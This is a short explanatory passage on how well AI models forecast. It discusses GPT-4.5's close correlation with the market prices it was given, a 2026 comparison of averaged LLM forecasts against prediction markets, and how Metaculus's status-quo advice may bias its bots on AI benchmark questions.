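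Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Averaging such forecasts with the market price counts the market's opinion twice, and if traders overreact to an AI release, the model's forecast will too. A model that isn't given the price may be less accurate. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average of several models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market (lower is better).

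It is less clear whether AI forecasters would correct people's tendency to underestimate AI. The questions in Metaculus's 2026 tournament ranged from petrol prices to elections, so the bots' overall score is weak evidence of how well they forecast AI benchmark results. Metaculus also tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That advice is sensible for most of its questions, since about two-thirds of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved no, but it could lead the bots to underestimate AI benchmark results too.
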